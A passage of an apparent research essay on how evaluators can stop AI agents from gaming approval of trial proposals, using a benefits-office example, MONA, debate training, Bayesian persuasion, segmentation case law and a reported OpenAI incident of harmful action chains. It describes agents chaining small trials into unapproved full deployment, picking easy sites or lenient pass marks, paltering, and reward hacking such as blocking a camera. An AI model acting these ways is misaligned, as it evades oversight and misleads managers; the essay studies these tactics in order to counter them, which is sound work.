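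For the benefits office, an auditor could check the arithmetic. If a failed 80% trial should lower the chance of success to 0.37 but the agent records 0.65, the auditor can ask why. The office would also need its own thresholds, because the protocol would leave the hypothesis unresolved at 0.37, when the office should already keep the old process. The log can supplement the decision rule but can't replace it, because an agent could record the right probability and still make the wrong recommendation, just as Opus 5.5 noticed the missing gene and chose it anyway.

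### What if the manager ignores the result?

People often fail to act on their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change to how the city communicated with residents, such as a simpler letter. The researchers asked whether the city had since used any of the versions it tested, and compared the answers with forecasts from 118 experts.

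| Effect found in the trial | Trials whose change the city adopted | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None or negative | 4 of 16 (25%) | 11% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 6 of 24 (25%) | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 10 of 33 (30%) | 47% |

The cities adopted 27% of the changes overall, and success in the trial made little difference. The adoption rate was 5 percentage points higher after a significant success than after the other results, but there were too few trials to rule out a moderate effect (95% interval roughly −15 to +26).

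A much better predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing communications but only 12% of new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues identify organisational inertia as a leading explanation, since a revised letter fits into an existing routine. The adopted changes achieved only a third of the improvement that cities would have gained by adopting every effective change.

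Most of that loss came from successful changes that cities didn't adopt, whereas the benefits office is more worried about adopting a failed one. Inertia could cause that too, because leaving the new software running may be easier than going back. The trial should therefore end automatically after eight weeks, so that continuing requires a decision from the manager.

Jowell's review describes pilots that could not have changed the policy. It identified well over 100 British pilots from a period of about five years, and drew on a survey of government departments and interviews with civil servants and three ministers. Some pilots were redundant because the policy was already firmly settled, often by a promise to voters. Other policies went nationwide before the pilot results were ready. When one pilot paid teenagers to stay in education, members of parliament from neighbouring areas pressed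 for their constituents to be paid too.

Ignoring an early result isn't always wrong. Jowell also heard of pilots that were too short and wrongly suggested that a policy had failed. Some pilots aren't meant to test whether a policy works. PIRU, a British policy research unit, lists other purposes, such as showing other areas how to carry out a policy or starting local change early. A result can also be useful for a different decision. One pilot tested extra payments for low-paid workers for several years. A new government then chose other measures, but the pilot helped to improve their design.

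Before the trial, the agent can ask whether the manager would be free to stop the change if the trial failed. If not, the agent should suggest monitoring the full change instead. If so, and the manager later makes the change despite a failed trial, the evaluator should score the agent's recommendation and not the manager's choice. Jowell recommends treating a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, and an agent that reports such a result should be treated the same way.

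## How can a series of small trials add up to full deployment?

Twenty trials of 10,000 claims each would put all 200,000 of the benefits office's yearly claims through the new process without anyone approving the full change. Each trial covers only 5% of the claims, so a manager who sees the proposals one at a time could reasonably approve each of them. But if the new process raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, each trial causes about 200 extra wrong decisions, and the twenty trials together cause about 4,000, as many as making the change everywhere at once.

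A rollout that grows at each step reaches full deployment sooner. Suppose the agent starts with 1% of new claims and asks to double the share each week. The share reaches 64% in the seventh week, and from the start of the eighth week the new process handles every new claim. An eight-week trial that began on the same day would still be running.

A chain of trials can form without a plan. An agent may propose another trial simply because the last one went smoothly and proposals earn reward. Several agents working in different districts could also produce a chain without any of them knowing the total. An evaluator who looked only for an intention to deceive would miss these cases.

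### How is an honest staged rollout different?

Making a change in stages is often sensible, because later stages can reveal problems too rare for a small trial to find. The office might try the new process on 2,000 claims, then on 20,000, and then decide about the rest. If neither trial turns up a serious error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on serious errors at about 300 a year after the first trial and about 30 after the second.

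| | Staged rollout | Trial chain |
|---|---|---|
| When the next stage starts | After the last result is in | Whenever somebody approves it |
| What a failure stops | The whole series | At most that one trial |
| What the proposal counts | All claims so far, against a stated total | Only the claims in this trial |
| Who decides on full deployment | The manager, with all the results | Nobody |

The chance that a harmful change gets through depends heavily on whether one failed trial ends the whole series. The 2,000-claim trial described earlier passes a harmful change 24% of the time. If a failure ends only that trial, the agent can try again in another district. The chance that at least one of five trials passes is then 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%, and the agent can cite that pass as grounds for going further. If a failure ends the series, all five trials must pass, and the harmful change gets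 through less than once in a thousand attempts.

Under the stricter rule, a harmless change would fail at least one of the five trials about one time in ten, so the manager needs some way to restart a series after a failure. If the agent has found and fixed a fault, a new trial is reasonable, but the proposal should describe the failed trial and what has changed since.

### Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change

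Suppose the office can undo each of twenty steps with probability 0.99, and the chances are independent. The chance that it can undo all of them is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so there is an 18% chance that at least one is permanent. Independence is a strong assumption. If reversals could fail only through a single shared cause, such as a corrupted backup, the chance of any permanent step would be just 1%, but all twenty steps would then be permanent.

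The trials can also depend on the same limited resources to undo them. Suppose caseworkers can correct 400 decisions a week. At an error rate of 7%, a trial of 10,000 claims produces 700 wrong decisions, which they could correct within the promised ten working days. Twenty such trials produce 14,000. If the office discovered the problem only at the end, the corrections would take 35 weeks, even though the ten-day promise was accurate for each trial on its own.

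Other losses result from the series as a whole rather than from any single trial. As each trial reduces the work of checking payslips, the office may stop replacing caseworkers who leave, until nobody there knows how to run the old process. One district's records may be easy to convert back while the other districts still use the old format, but not once the office has switched off the software that reads it. And once every district uses the new process, the office has no current claims from the old one for comparison, so it may be unable to tell whether the change caused a rise in errors.

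Each proposal should therefore explain how the office would undo both the proposed step and everything done before it. The office could check the explanation by moving one district back to payslips before the final stage. It should also keep enough trained caseworkers to run the old process until the manager has decided on the full change.

### Watching the whole sequence

OpenAI had a related problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how, during limited internal use, the model took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company's pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour, and it paused access to the model.

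It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of actions so far, instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention when it published its account several weeks later. OpenAI gives no rates and acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat what it did the first time. The episode is good evidence that checking single actions can miss a problem, but weaker evidence of how much trajectory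 monitoring helps.

A monitor in the benefits office would have to track trials across sessions, since a chain of trials could run for months. It could check each new proposal against a register of every trial that involves claims, and alert the manager when the proposal continues an earlier trial. This could catch a chain after it had begun, but the agent might still have a reason to start one.

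### Can training remove the reason to build a chain?

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. This helps when an early step makes later success possible, but it also rewards an agent for setting up a later exploit. Suppose each approved trial earns one point and twenty trials would complete the change. If the first is a token trial that cannot fail, the agent collects all 20 points. An informative first trial, like the 80% trial described earlier, fails 38% of the time. If a failure ends the series, an agent that starts with the informative trial averages only 1 + 0.62 × 19 = 12.8 points, so training would favour the token trial.

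Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In MONA, a developer trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. For the first of the twenty proposals, the two methods compare like this:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning (without discounting): r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀
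- MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r is the reward for each proposal and a₁ is the overseer's estimate for the first one. The nineteen later points no longer count against an informative trial. If the overseer expects that trial to help the manager, the trial scores higher than the token.

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For one sorting problem, it repeated the same test ten times on an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality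 tests.

In the second setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then use the summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its score.

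The third was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training | Blocked the camera for extra reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
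| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The ideal overseer already knew the value of every move for an agent that behaved as intended, which is more than any manager knows about a trial. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best run still showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

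### What MONA would leave to the reviewer

MONA would not stop an agent from proposing twenty trials if each one earned a point by itself. Every proposal would then be a small, single-step reward hack, which Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't prevent. The developer would also have to change the reward so that it doesn't grow when the agent splits one trial into several.

The overseer's estimate also has to account for the whole series. A reviewer who considers only the 10,000 claims in the latest proposal might rate the twentieth trial as highly as the first. A reviewer who knows that 190,000 claims have already gone through the new process would see that the twentieth trial completes the rollout, and would rate it accordingly.

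The reviewer needs to estimate a trial's value by judging whether the plan makes sense, before seeing what it achieves. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a separate, unchanging model and checking that model's decision. The reward hacking returned because the first model learned to write summaries that steered the second. Similarly, an office reviewer who rated each trial by whether it led to further approved trials would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

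The developer must also choose how much counts as one step. If a single proposal can cover a year of trials, it can contain the entire chain. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also found that agents that optimised over more steps of the grid game were more likely to block the camera.

MONA can make an agent less useful, because the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. For example, the three 60% trials discussed earlier are worth something only together, and a reviewer who missed this would discourage a series that the office should run. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred better monitoring. They also warned that an agent with no incentive to follow a harmful sequence may still do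 so by accident.

### A shared budget for all the trials

A limit on the total size of all trials can work even if nobody foresees the series. The office might allow the new process to decide at most 10,000 claims before the manager rules on the full change. The original trial would use 2,000, and a second stage could use the remaining 8,000. After that, the agent would have to ask for a decision instead of another trial. If the change raised the error rate by two percentage points, the limit would keep the number of extra wrong decisions to about 200.

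Medical researchers set a similar limit on the total risk of a false alarm. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if researchers analyse a trial's data several times as they accumulate, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the overall risk rises to about 14% with five analyses and 25% with twenty. Researchers therefore fix the total risk in advance and divide it among the planned analyses. In the simplest version, a total of 5% allows 1% for each of five analyses or 0.25% for each of twenty, so the overall risk stays within 5% however many analyses they plan.

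The office needs both a budget for claims, which limits how many people a mistake can reach, and a budget for statistical risk, which limits how easily repeated trials could mislead the manager. Claims add up exactly, but risks overlap when the analyses share data, so dividing the risk equally is more cautious than necessary.

A budget can also fail, because the agent may treat 10,000 claims as an allowance to use up when 2,000 would have been enough to answer the question. If the budget refills every January, the chain of trials can continue the next year. A plain count also gives every claim the same weight, although an error does more harm to a family with no savings. The office could set a lower limit for such families, or leave them out until the last stage, as long as that stage tests the process on them before the manager decides.

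### What happened when developers split their projects

Judges have dealt with similar chains in environmental law. European Union law requires projects likely to have significant effects on the environment to be assessed before work begins. Ireland exempted several kinds of project below a certain size, such as peat extraction on less than 50 hectares. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion, partly because it had not ensured that developers couldn't escape assessment by splitting projects.

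The European Commission, which brought the case, gave the example of a bog called Clonfinane, where a company began extracting peat in 1994 on an area below the threshold. When somebody asked in 1996 whether the work needed an assessment, it already covered more than 50 hectares. The Commission also cited a survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in archaeological remains, which counted 59 new sites where people had cleared land for farming. The sites covered 256 hectares, an average of about four each, and Ireland didn't dispute that much of the clearance had gone ahead without any assessment.

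Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The judges replied that no proof was needed, because the fault lay in the wording of the rules and the law aimed to prevent damage before it happened. An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to the trial norm. If the rules let an agent run twenty separate trials of 10,000 claims without a decision on the total, the office should correct the rules before an agent exploits them.

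American judges developed more detailed tests for what they call *segmentation*. The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al v. FERC* (2014) concerned a company that upgraded almost 200 miles of gas pipeline through four projects in quick succession. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviewed each project separately and found that the third, about 40 miles long, would have no significant environmental impact. According to the groups that sued, the third project cleared 265 acres of forest, and the four together permanently deforested 628.

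The judges ruled that FERC should have considered the projects together. They asked whether each project had sensible end points and whether it would be useful without the others. FERC argued that one end point was no more logical than another. The judges replied that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline a foot at a time. Two more questions came from an earlier case: whether a project leaves alternatives open, and whether it commits money to the projects that follow.

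The benefits office manager could ask all four questions about a trial: why it stops at 10,000 claims, whether it would be worth running if no other trial followed, whether the office could still choose payslips afterwards, and whether the trial pays for software that only a full rollout would need. If a trial is useful only as part of a series, the manager should judge the whole series as one proposal.

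The pipeline company said it had not known at the start that it would upgrade the whole line. The judges accepted that this might be true, but they relied on the fact that the connections had become clear by the time FERC reviewed the third project. A manager who recognises at the seventh trial that the trials form a chain should likewise review all seven, whether or not the agent planned them as a series.

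### Who decides what counts as the same action?

American law has since moved towards letting agencies decide the scope of their own reviews. In May 2025, in a case about an 85-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's choice of scope if it is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) calls the ruling a potential departure from the traditional concern with cumulative effects and segmentation. In January 2026, the government also finalised its withdrawal of the general regulations on environmental review, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* (2026) notes that those regulations had contained the binding requirement to consider cumulative effects.

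The consequences soon appeared in pipeline cases. *DC Circuit Embraces Seven County in FERC Pipeline Review Proceeding* (Mallen, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges upheld the approval of a 1,000-foot pipeline across the Mexican border. They rejected the argument that FERC had improperly limited its analysis of a connected 155-mile pipeline.

The Fifth Circuit's *Gas Transmission Northwest, L.L.C. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2025) shows how a label can affect what gets reviewed. In 2019 a company told investors about a project to increase its pipeline's capacity, partly by installing larger compressors. Four months later it notified FERC that it would replace three old compressors with the larger models, limited to the old capacity. Replacements generally needed no environmental review. In October 2021, as the new compressors began to enter service, the company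 applied to expand capacity at the same three stations. FERC's review covered the $75 million expansion but not the $251 million replacements.

The company had given ordinary reasons for the replacements. The old machines dated from the early 1970s, and the company said the new model was the nearest reliable size. The judges did not decide whether FERC should have approved the new machines as replacements, because nobody had challenged that approval directly. They noted that FERC had acknowledged a dependence between the two pieces of work, but deferred to its view that these were separate projects.

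The deference that judges show a specialist agency gives the benefits office no reason to defer to an agent that earns reward for each new trial. Such an agent could call its first trial "income verification", its second "backlog relief" and its third "data quality", even though it decides claims from tax records in all three. Before the first trial, the manager should define the action by what it does to claimants, for example as "deciding a claim from any record other than the claimant's own payslips". That definition would also cover a switch to bank data.

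The office should count claims in its own database, whichever agent handled them, because an agent could escape a per-agent limit by passing the next district to another agent. Ireland's rule on new forests had the same gap. It added up neighbouring areas that the same applicant had planted within three years, but the CJEU found that different developers could still plant next to one another if each stayed below 70 hectares.

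A definition can also be too broad. The D.C. Circuit distinguished the pipeline in its case from a network of roads, where every section helps traffic on the others, so no section would ever count as separate. If the office counted every trial involving a claim against one budget, a test of clearer letters could leave no room for testing tax records. An agent that considers two trials unrelated should be able to argue for separate budgets, but the manager should decide.

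Even a count from the database can miss part of a chain. A caseworker might look up a tax record at the agent's suggestion and type in the figure by hand, so the claim would look as if it had gone through the old process. To count these claims, the office would have to record where each income figure came from.

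## What happens when the agent picks the trial most likely to be approved?

The benefits office manager first decides whether to approve the trial and, weeks later, whether to put every claim through the new process. An agent rewarded for getting the trial approved will learn to propose trials that look cheap, safe and familiar, while one rewarded for getting the full change approved will learn to design trials that the change is likely to pass.

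These rewards can favour different trials. A manager would probably let an agent spend two days on fifty easy claims, because little can go wrong. But a manager who doubts the change won't extend it to 200,000 claims based on such a weak result. The agent needs a more convincing trial to persuade that manager, and it can design one to suit itself without lying.

### How an honest test can double the chance of a yes

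*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and will convict if guilt becomes at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the forensic tests and the witnesses but must report everything they reveal. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which leads to a conviction 60% of the time. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still convicts, because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

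The same calculation works in the benefits office. Suppose the change has a 0.3 chance of success instead of 0.7. Going ahead would lose 40 units on average, so the manager will refuse unless a trial raises the chance to at least 0.5. A perfect trial wins approval 30% of the time and is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 units. The best trial for the agent always passes good changes and passes bad ones with probability 3/7:

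- Chance of a pass: 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6
- Chance of success after a pass: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The manager now approves twice as often, but half of the approved changes fail. The gains and losses cancel out, so the trial is worth nothing to the office.

This works because the manager was going to refuse anyway, so a failed trial leaves the agent no worse off. The agent can therefore design a trial in which a failure is conclusive and a pass is only just convincing enough for the manager to approve.

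An agent can come close to this ideal by changing one number in the decision rule. Take the trial with 2,000 claims in each group, and suppose again that a failed change raises the error rate from 5% to 7%. The limit in the table is the rise in errors at which the change fails the trial.

| Trial | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Chance of approval | Value to the office (units) |
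|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trial | 100% | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Limit of 1 percentage point | 92% | 9% | 34% | 22 |
| Limit of 1.5 points | 98% | 24% | 46% | 13 |
| Limit of 1.85 points | Nearly 100% | 41% | 58% | 1 |
| Agent's ideal trial | 100% | 43% | 60% | 0 |

Raising the limit from 1.5 to 1.85 points removes nearly all of the trial's value, even though the trial would still have 4,000 random claims and an honest count of errors. A limit of 2 points would be too high for the agent's purposes, because a pass would raise the chance of success only to 0.47, and a manager who did the calculation would refuse. A manager who trusted the pass without doing the calculation would lose about 4 units on average.

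The agent's best choice is different when the manager already leans towards approval. At the original 0.7 chance of success, the manager will go ahead unless a trial gives a reason not to, so an informative trial can only reduce the chance of approval. A perfect trial reduces it from 100% to 70%, and the 80% trial described earlier reduces it to 62%, while a token trial keeps it at 100%. An evaluator should therefore look for token trials when managers are keen and for generous pass marks when they are sceptical. A developer who tested the agent only with keen managers could miss the generous pass marks.

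### Stopping as soon as the answer is yes

An agent doesn't need to design the test if it can choose when to stop. Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) models a drug company that gathers evidence bit by bit, publishes all of it and decides when to apply for approval. The company gains the same amount from approval whether or not the drug works. If it can make one take-it-or-leave-it application, it stops as soon as the evidence is just enough for the regulator to approve. When research is free and delay doesn't matter, this gives the same result as the prosecutor's investigation. An agent that kept adding random claims until the manager's belief reached either 0.5 or zero would reach 0.5 in 60% of cases.

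A fixed end date, such as the eight weeks in the good proposal, takes this choice away from the agent. The manager can also announce a higher standard in advance. If the manager will refuse any change with less than a 0.75 chance of success, the agent's best trial wins approval 40% of the time and is worth 20 units. With a standard of 0.9, the agent's best trial wins approval 33% of the time and is worth about 27 units. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, if research is free and the regulator commits to its standard before the research begins, the regulator ends up with full information.

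Such a promise is hard for the manager to keep, because going ahead is worth 40 units once a trial has raised the chance of success to 0.7. Research also costs money in practice, and a demanding standard can lead the company to give up too soon. Henry and Ottaviani find that costs and delay largely reverse their ranking, so society often does better when the company decides when to apply.

Part of that reversal comes from counting the company's gain from approval as a benefit to society. An agent's reward benefits nobody, so this part doesn't apply to the office. But a very high standard could still make the agent abandon a good change too soon if it loses points for every week of testing.

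### Easy sites, flattering measures and short trials

The choice of place can bias a result even when every trial is sound. Opower, an American company, mailed households energy-saving tips and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households, in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%.

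Allcott used data on 508,000 households in those ten trials to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as electric heating. The actual average saving was 1.26%, and two standard methods overpredicted it by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. Nationwide, that error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560–920 million. The predictions for individual sites showed no correlation with the actual savings there, so adjusting for known household characteristics did not solve the problem.

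Richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner and responded to it more strongly, and many electricity companies began with their heaviest users. Allcott considers it rational to start where a programme works best if the company can't reach everybody at once. An agent could produce the same bias just by suggesting the district that seems readiest.

Suppose the change adds two percentage points of error across the office but only half a point in a district where large employers file their records promptly. With the 1.5-point limit, this harmful change would pass a trial in that district 92% of the time, even if the agent drew the claims at random within the district. Quadrupling the sample would raise the figure to almost 100%, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the district's half-point increase, which is below the limit.

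The agent can also choose what to measure. The good proposal tracks the median number of days to a decision, which wouldn't rise even if the slowest tenth of claimants had to wait another three months. A short trial also makes the change look better than it is, because the time savings appear before most complaints about wrong decisions arrive.

An agent could also collect many results and report only the best. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large batch with the same number of random ones. Which set tells a reviewer more depends on the shape of the chance variation. With normal, bell-shaped variation, extremely high results are rare, so the best ones fall close together, and a reviewer who raises the pass mark to allow for the selection makes better decisions than with random results. Selection makes the reviewer's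 decisions worse when the variation is exponential, which produces more extreme highs.

A reviewer can make this correction only if they know that someone selected the results and how many they chose from. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which some people played researchers and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the researchers' work. The researchers selected samples much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. The agent should therefore have to report how many districts, measures and time periods it examined before choosing the ones in its proposal.

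### What do models learn when approval is the reward?

An early experiment suggested that training for approval could make models more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to rate well. They then gave people three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

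After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests. An agent could similarly learn which parts of a trial proposal a manager usually checks.

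A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, weakens the evidence from the stories. It found that the reward model, the program that scored answers during training, was never given the stories. The model being trained was given extracts so short that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to settle the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could earn reward mainly by sounding right. When the re-examination gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. The re-examination covered only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, but it suggests that the harm depends heavily on what the reviewer can check. A manager who sees only the agent's summary is in much the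 same position as the reward model without the stories.

An agent can also win approval through its wording. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but on one benchmark the model also used much more empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and *paltering* (creating a false impression with true statements). In a trial proposal, "this follows the approach of our successful spring pilot" could be paltering if the pilot tested something else.

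*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) went further and rewarded models only for changing another model's judgments about criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. After this training, the models used substantially more false information and misrepresentation, especially when the other model was harder to persuade. The experiment is an extreme case because it rewarded persuasion alone, but it suggests a risk in raising the standard for approval. An agent facing a strict manager might misreport its results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is not allowed to do. A higher standard is safer if the manager gets the error counts directly from the office's database.

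### Do reviewers read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic reported the test while explaining why it had replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline during a session suggests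 that repetition makes people less careful.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A trial proposal is more like a plan than a request to run one command, so a manager may well read the first few carefully. If the agent sends a hundred small proposals, the manager will probably start to treat them as routine. The office should therefore ask the manager for a few substantial decisions and leave minor adjustments to written rules.

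Routine approval also makes a poor training signal. If a manager approves nearly everything, the agent learns mostly from the few refusals. If those are mostly refusals of long or inconvenient trials, the agent would learn to avoid such trials, whatever their value.

### Approval also reflects real merits

Managers have good reasons to prefer trials that put few claimants at risk, are easy to undo and come with a clear explanation. An agent that ignored the chance of approval might propose excellent trials that nobody would run. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgment when they have something worth reading. The corrected story experiment suggests that training for approval can improve a model's work when the reviewer has the relevant facts.

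Approval is therefore useful as one part of the reward, but it can't be the whole reward, because a trial can be safe and clear without being informative. The token trial of fifty easy claims is very safe, and a manager could understand it in a minute, but it would teach the manager little.

### Taking the choice away from the agent

A lottery can prevent the agent from picking an easy site. In Allcott's data, savings at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically differ from the overall average by about 0.14 points, much less than the overpredictions from the first ten sites. A single random site would typically be off by 0.45 points, so the office should draw several districts or, better, draw claims from all of them.

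The manager could choose the sites instead, but a manager who wants the change might favour an easy district too. A lottery also fails if districts can decline. Allcott cites an American evaluation of job training that approached 200 centres, but only 16 agreed to take part. The office would need the authority to include whichever districts it drew.

Even with a lottery, the agent could set the measure, the end date and the pass mark. The office could also take those choices away from the agent by having a second agent design the trial. The designer should earn nothing when the manager approves the change. The proposing agent may know the most about where harm could appear, so it should be required to list the likely problems, and the designer should look for others. But if the office kept hiring only designers whose trials went smoothly, the designers would soon have the same incentive as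 the proposer.

The manager can also keep an independent check in reserve without telling the agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information after an incriminating result would help the judge, because the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge exactly undecided. In the office, a check that is right 80% of the time would be worth 30 units each time the agent's ideal trial passes, or 18 units on average. These figures apply only if the agent doesn't know about the check when it designs the trial, since an agent that expected the check would design the trial differently.

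### Would a rival agent help?

A second agent could propose a competing trial, but its reward must be designed as carefully as the first agent's. Suppose the second agent earns a point whenever the manager refuses the full change, and the change has a 0.7 chance of success. The trial that earns this agent the most points fails every bad change and just under three in seven good ones. The manager then refuses nearly 60% of the time, and the office gains almost nothing compared with going ahead without a trial.

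The rivalry is more useful if each agent can respond to the other with a further trial. The proposing agent can't safely stop when the manager is barely convinced, because the rival could add a small test that might change the decision back to no. For the same reason, the rival can't safely stop when the manager is only slightly inclined to say no. In this simple model, the agents keep adding trials until no doubt remains. A real office would run out of time first, and every extra trial would expose more claimants to errors.

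Having the rival criticise the proposed trial takes fewer resources. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable and the solutions got worse. They then also trained the same model as a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution.

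The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and mostly held up as training continued. Adding a round in which the solver answered the criticism could compensate for an even weaker judge. One model played both solver and critic, so opposing rewards may matter more than having two separate models.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, whereas the best trial design depends on the office's stakes. A short written objection to each proposal still seems worth trying, especially if it must name one change that would make the trial more informative.

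### Scoring approvals against what happened later

An evaluator could wait to see whether the approved change succeeds. Suppose the agent earns one point when the manager approves the change and loses two if the change later fails. An approved success then earns the agent one point and an approved failure loses it one, in the same proportion as the office's gains and losses. When the chance of success is 0.3, the agent would average 0.22 points with the 1-point limit but only 0.01 with the 1.85-point limit. When the chance is 0.7, the agent would average 0.4 points with a trial that is a formality and about 0.62 with the full trial and the 1.5-point limit.

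Kamenica and Gentzkow reach a similar conclusion about a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist's best choice is a study that reveals everything if the policy they want depends strongly enough on the facts, and no study at all if it depends on them only weakly. Penalising failures makes the agent's interests depend more on the facts.

The penalty works only if the office finds the failures. If it finds half of them, the penalty would have to be four points instead of two to have the same average effect. The office would need to keep checking a random sample of decisions after full deployment and keep some claims on the old process for comparison.

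When Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge in their experiment with a check against the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%, higher than with the critic. But the gap between the model's rewards on training problems and on new ones was wider than with an AI judge, so scoring against outcomes doesn't guarantee that good behaviour will carry over to new problems. A failed benefits process might also take months to show up, whereas a mathematics answer can be checked in moments. During those months, the agent would have a reason to influence how the office counts errors, an incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

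The office would also never learn whether the changes its manager refused would have worked, so an evaluator who looked only at approved changes couldn't tell a careful agent from one whose trials were too harsh. The office could learn more by occasionally running a second, independently designed trial of a change that failed its first.

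## How could evaluators reward informative trials?

An evaluator can check a reward before any training starts by working out which trial would earn the agent the most. Suppose the change to tax records has a 0.7 chance of success, the office stands to gain or lose 100 units, and the agent can propose one of four trials:

- **Easy claims:** fifty claims from people with one employer. Every change passes, good or bad.
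- **Lenient trial:** 98% of good changes pass, but so do 90% of bad ones.
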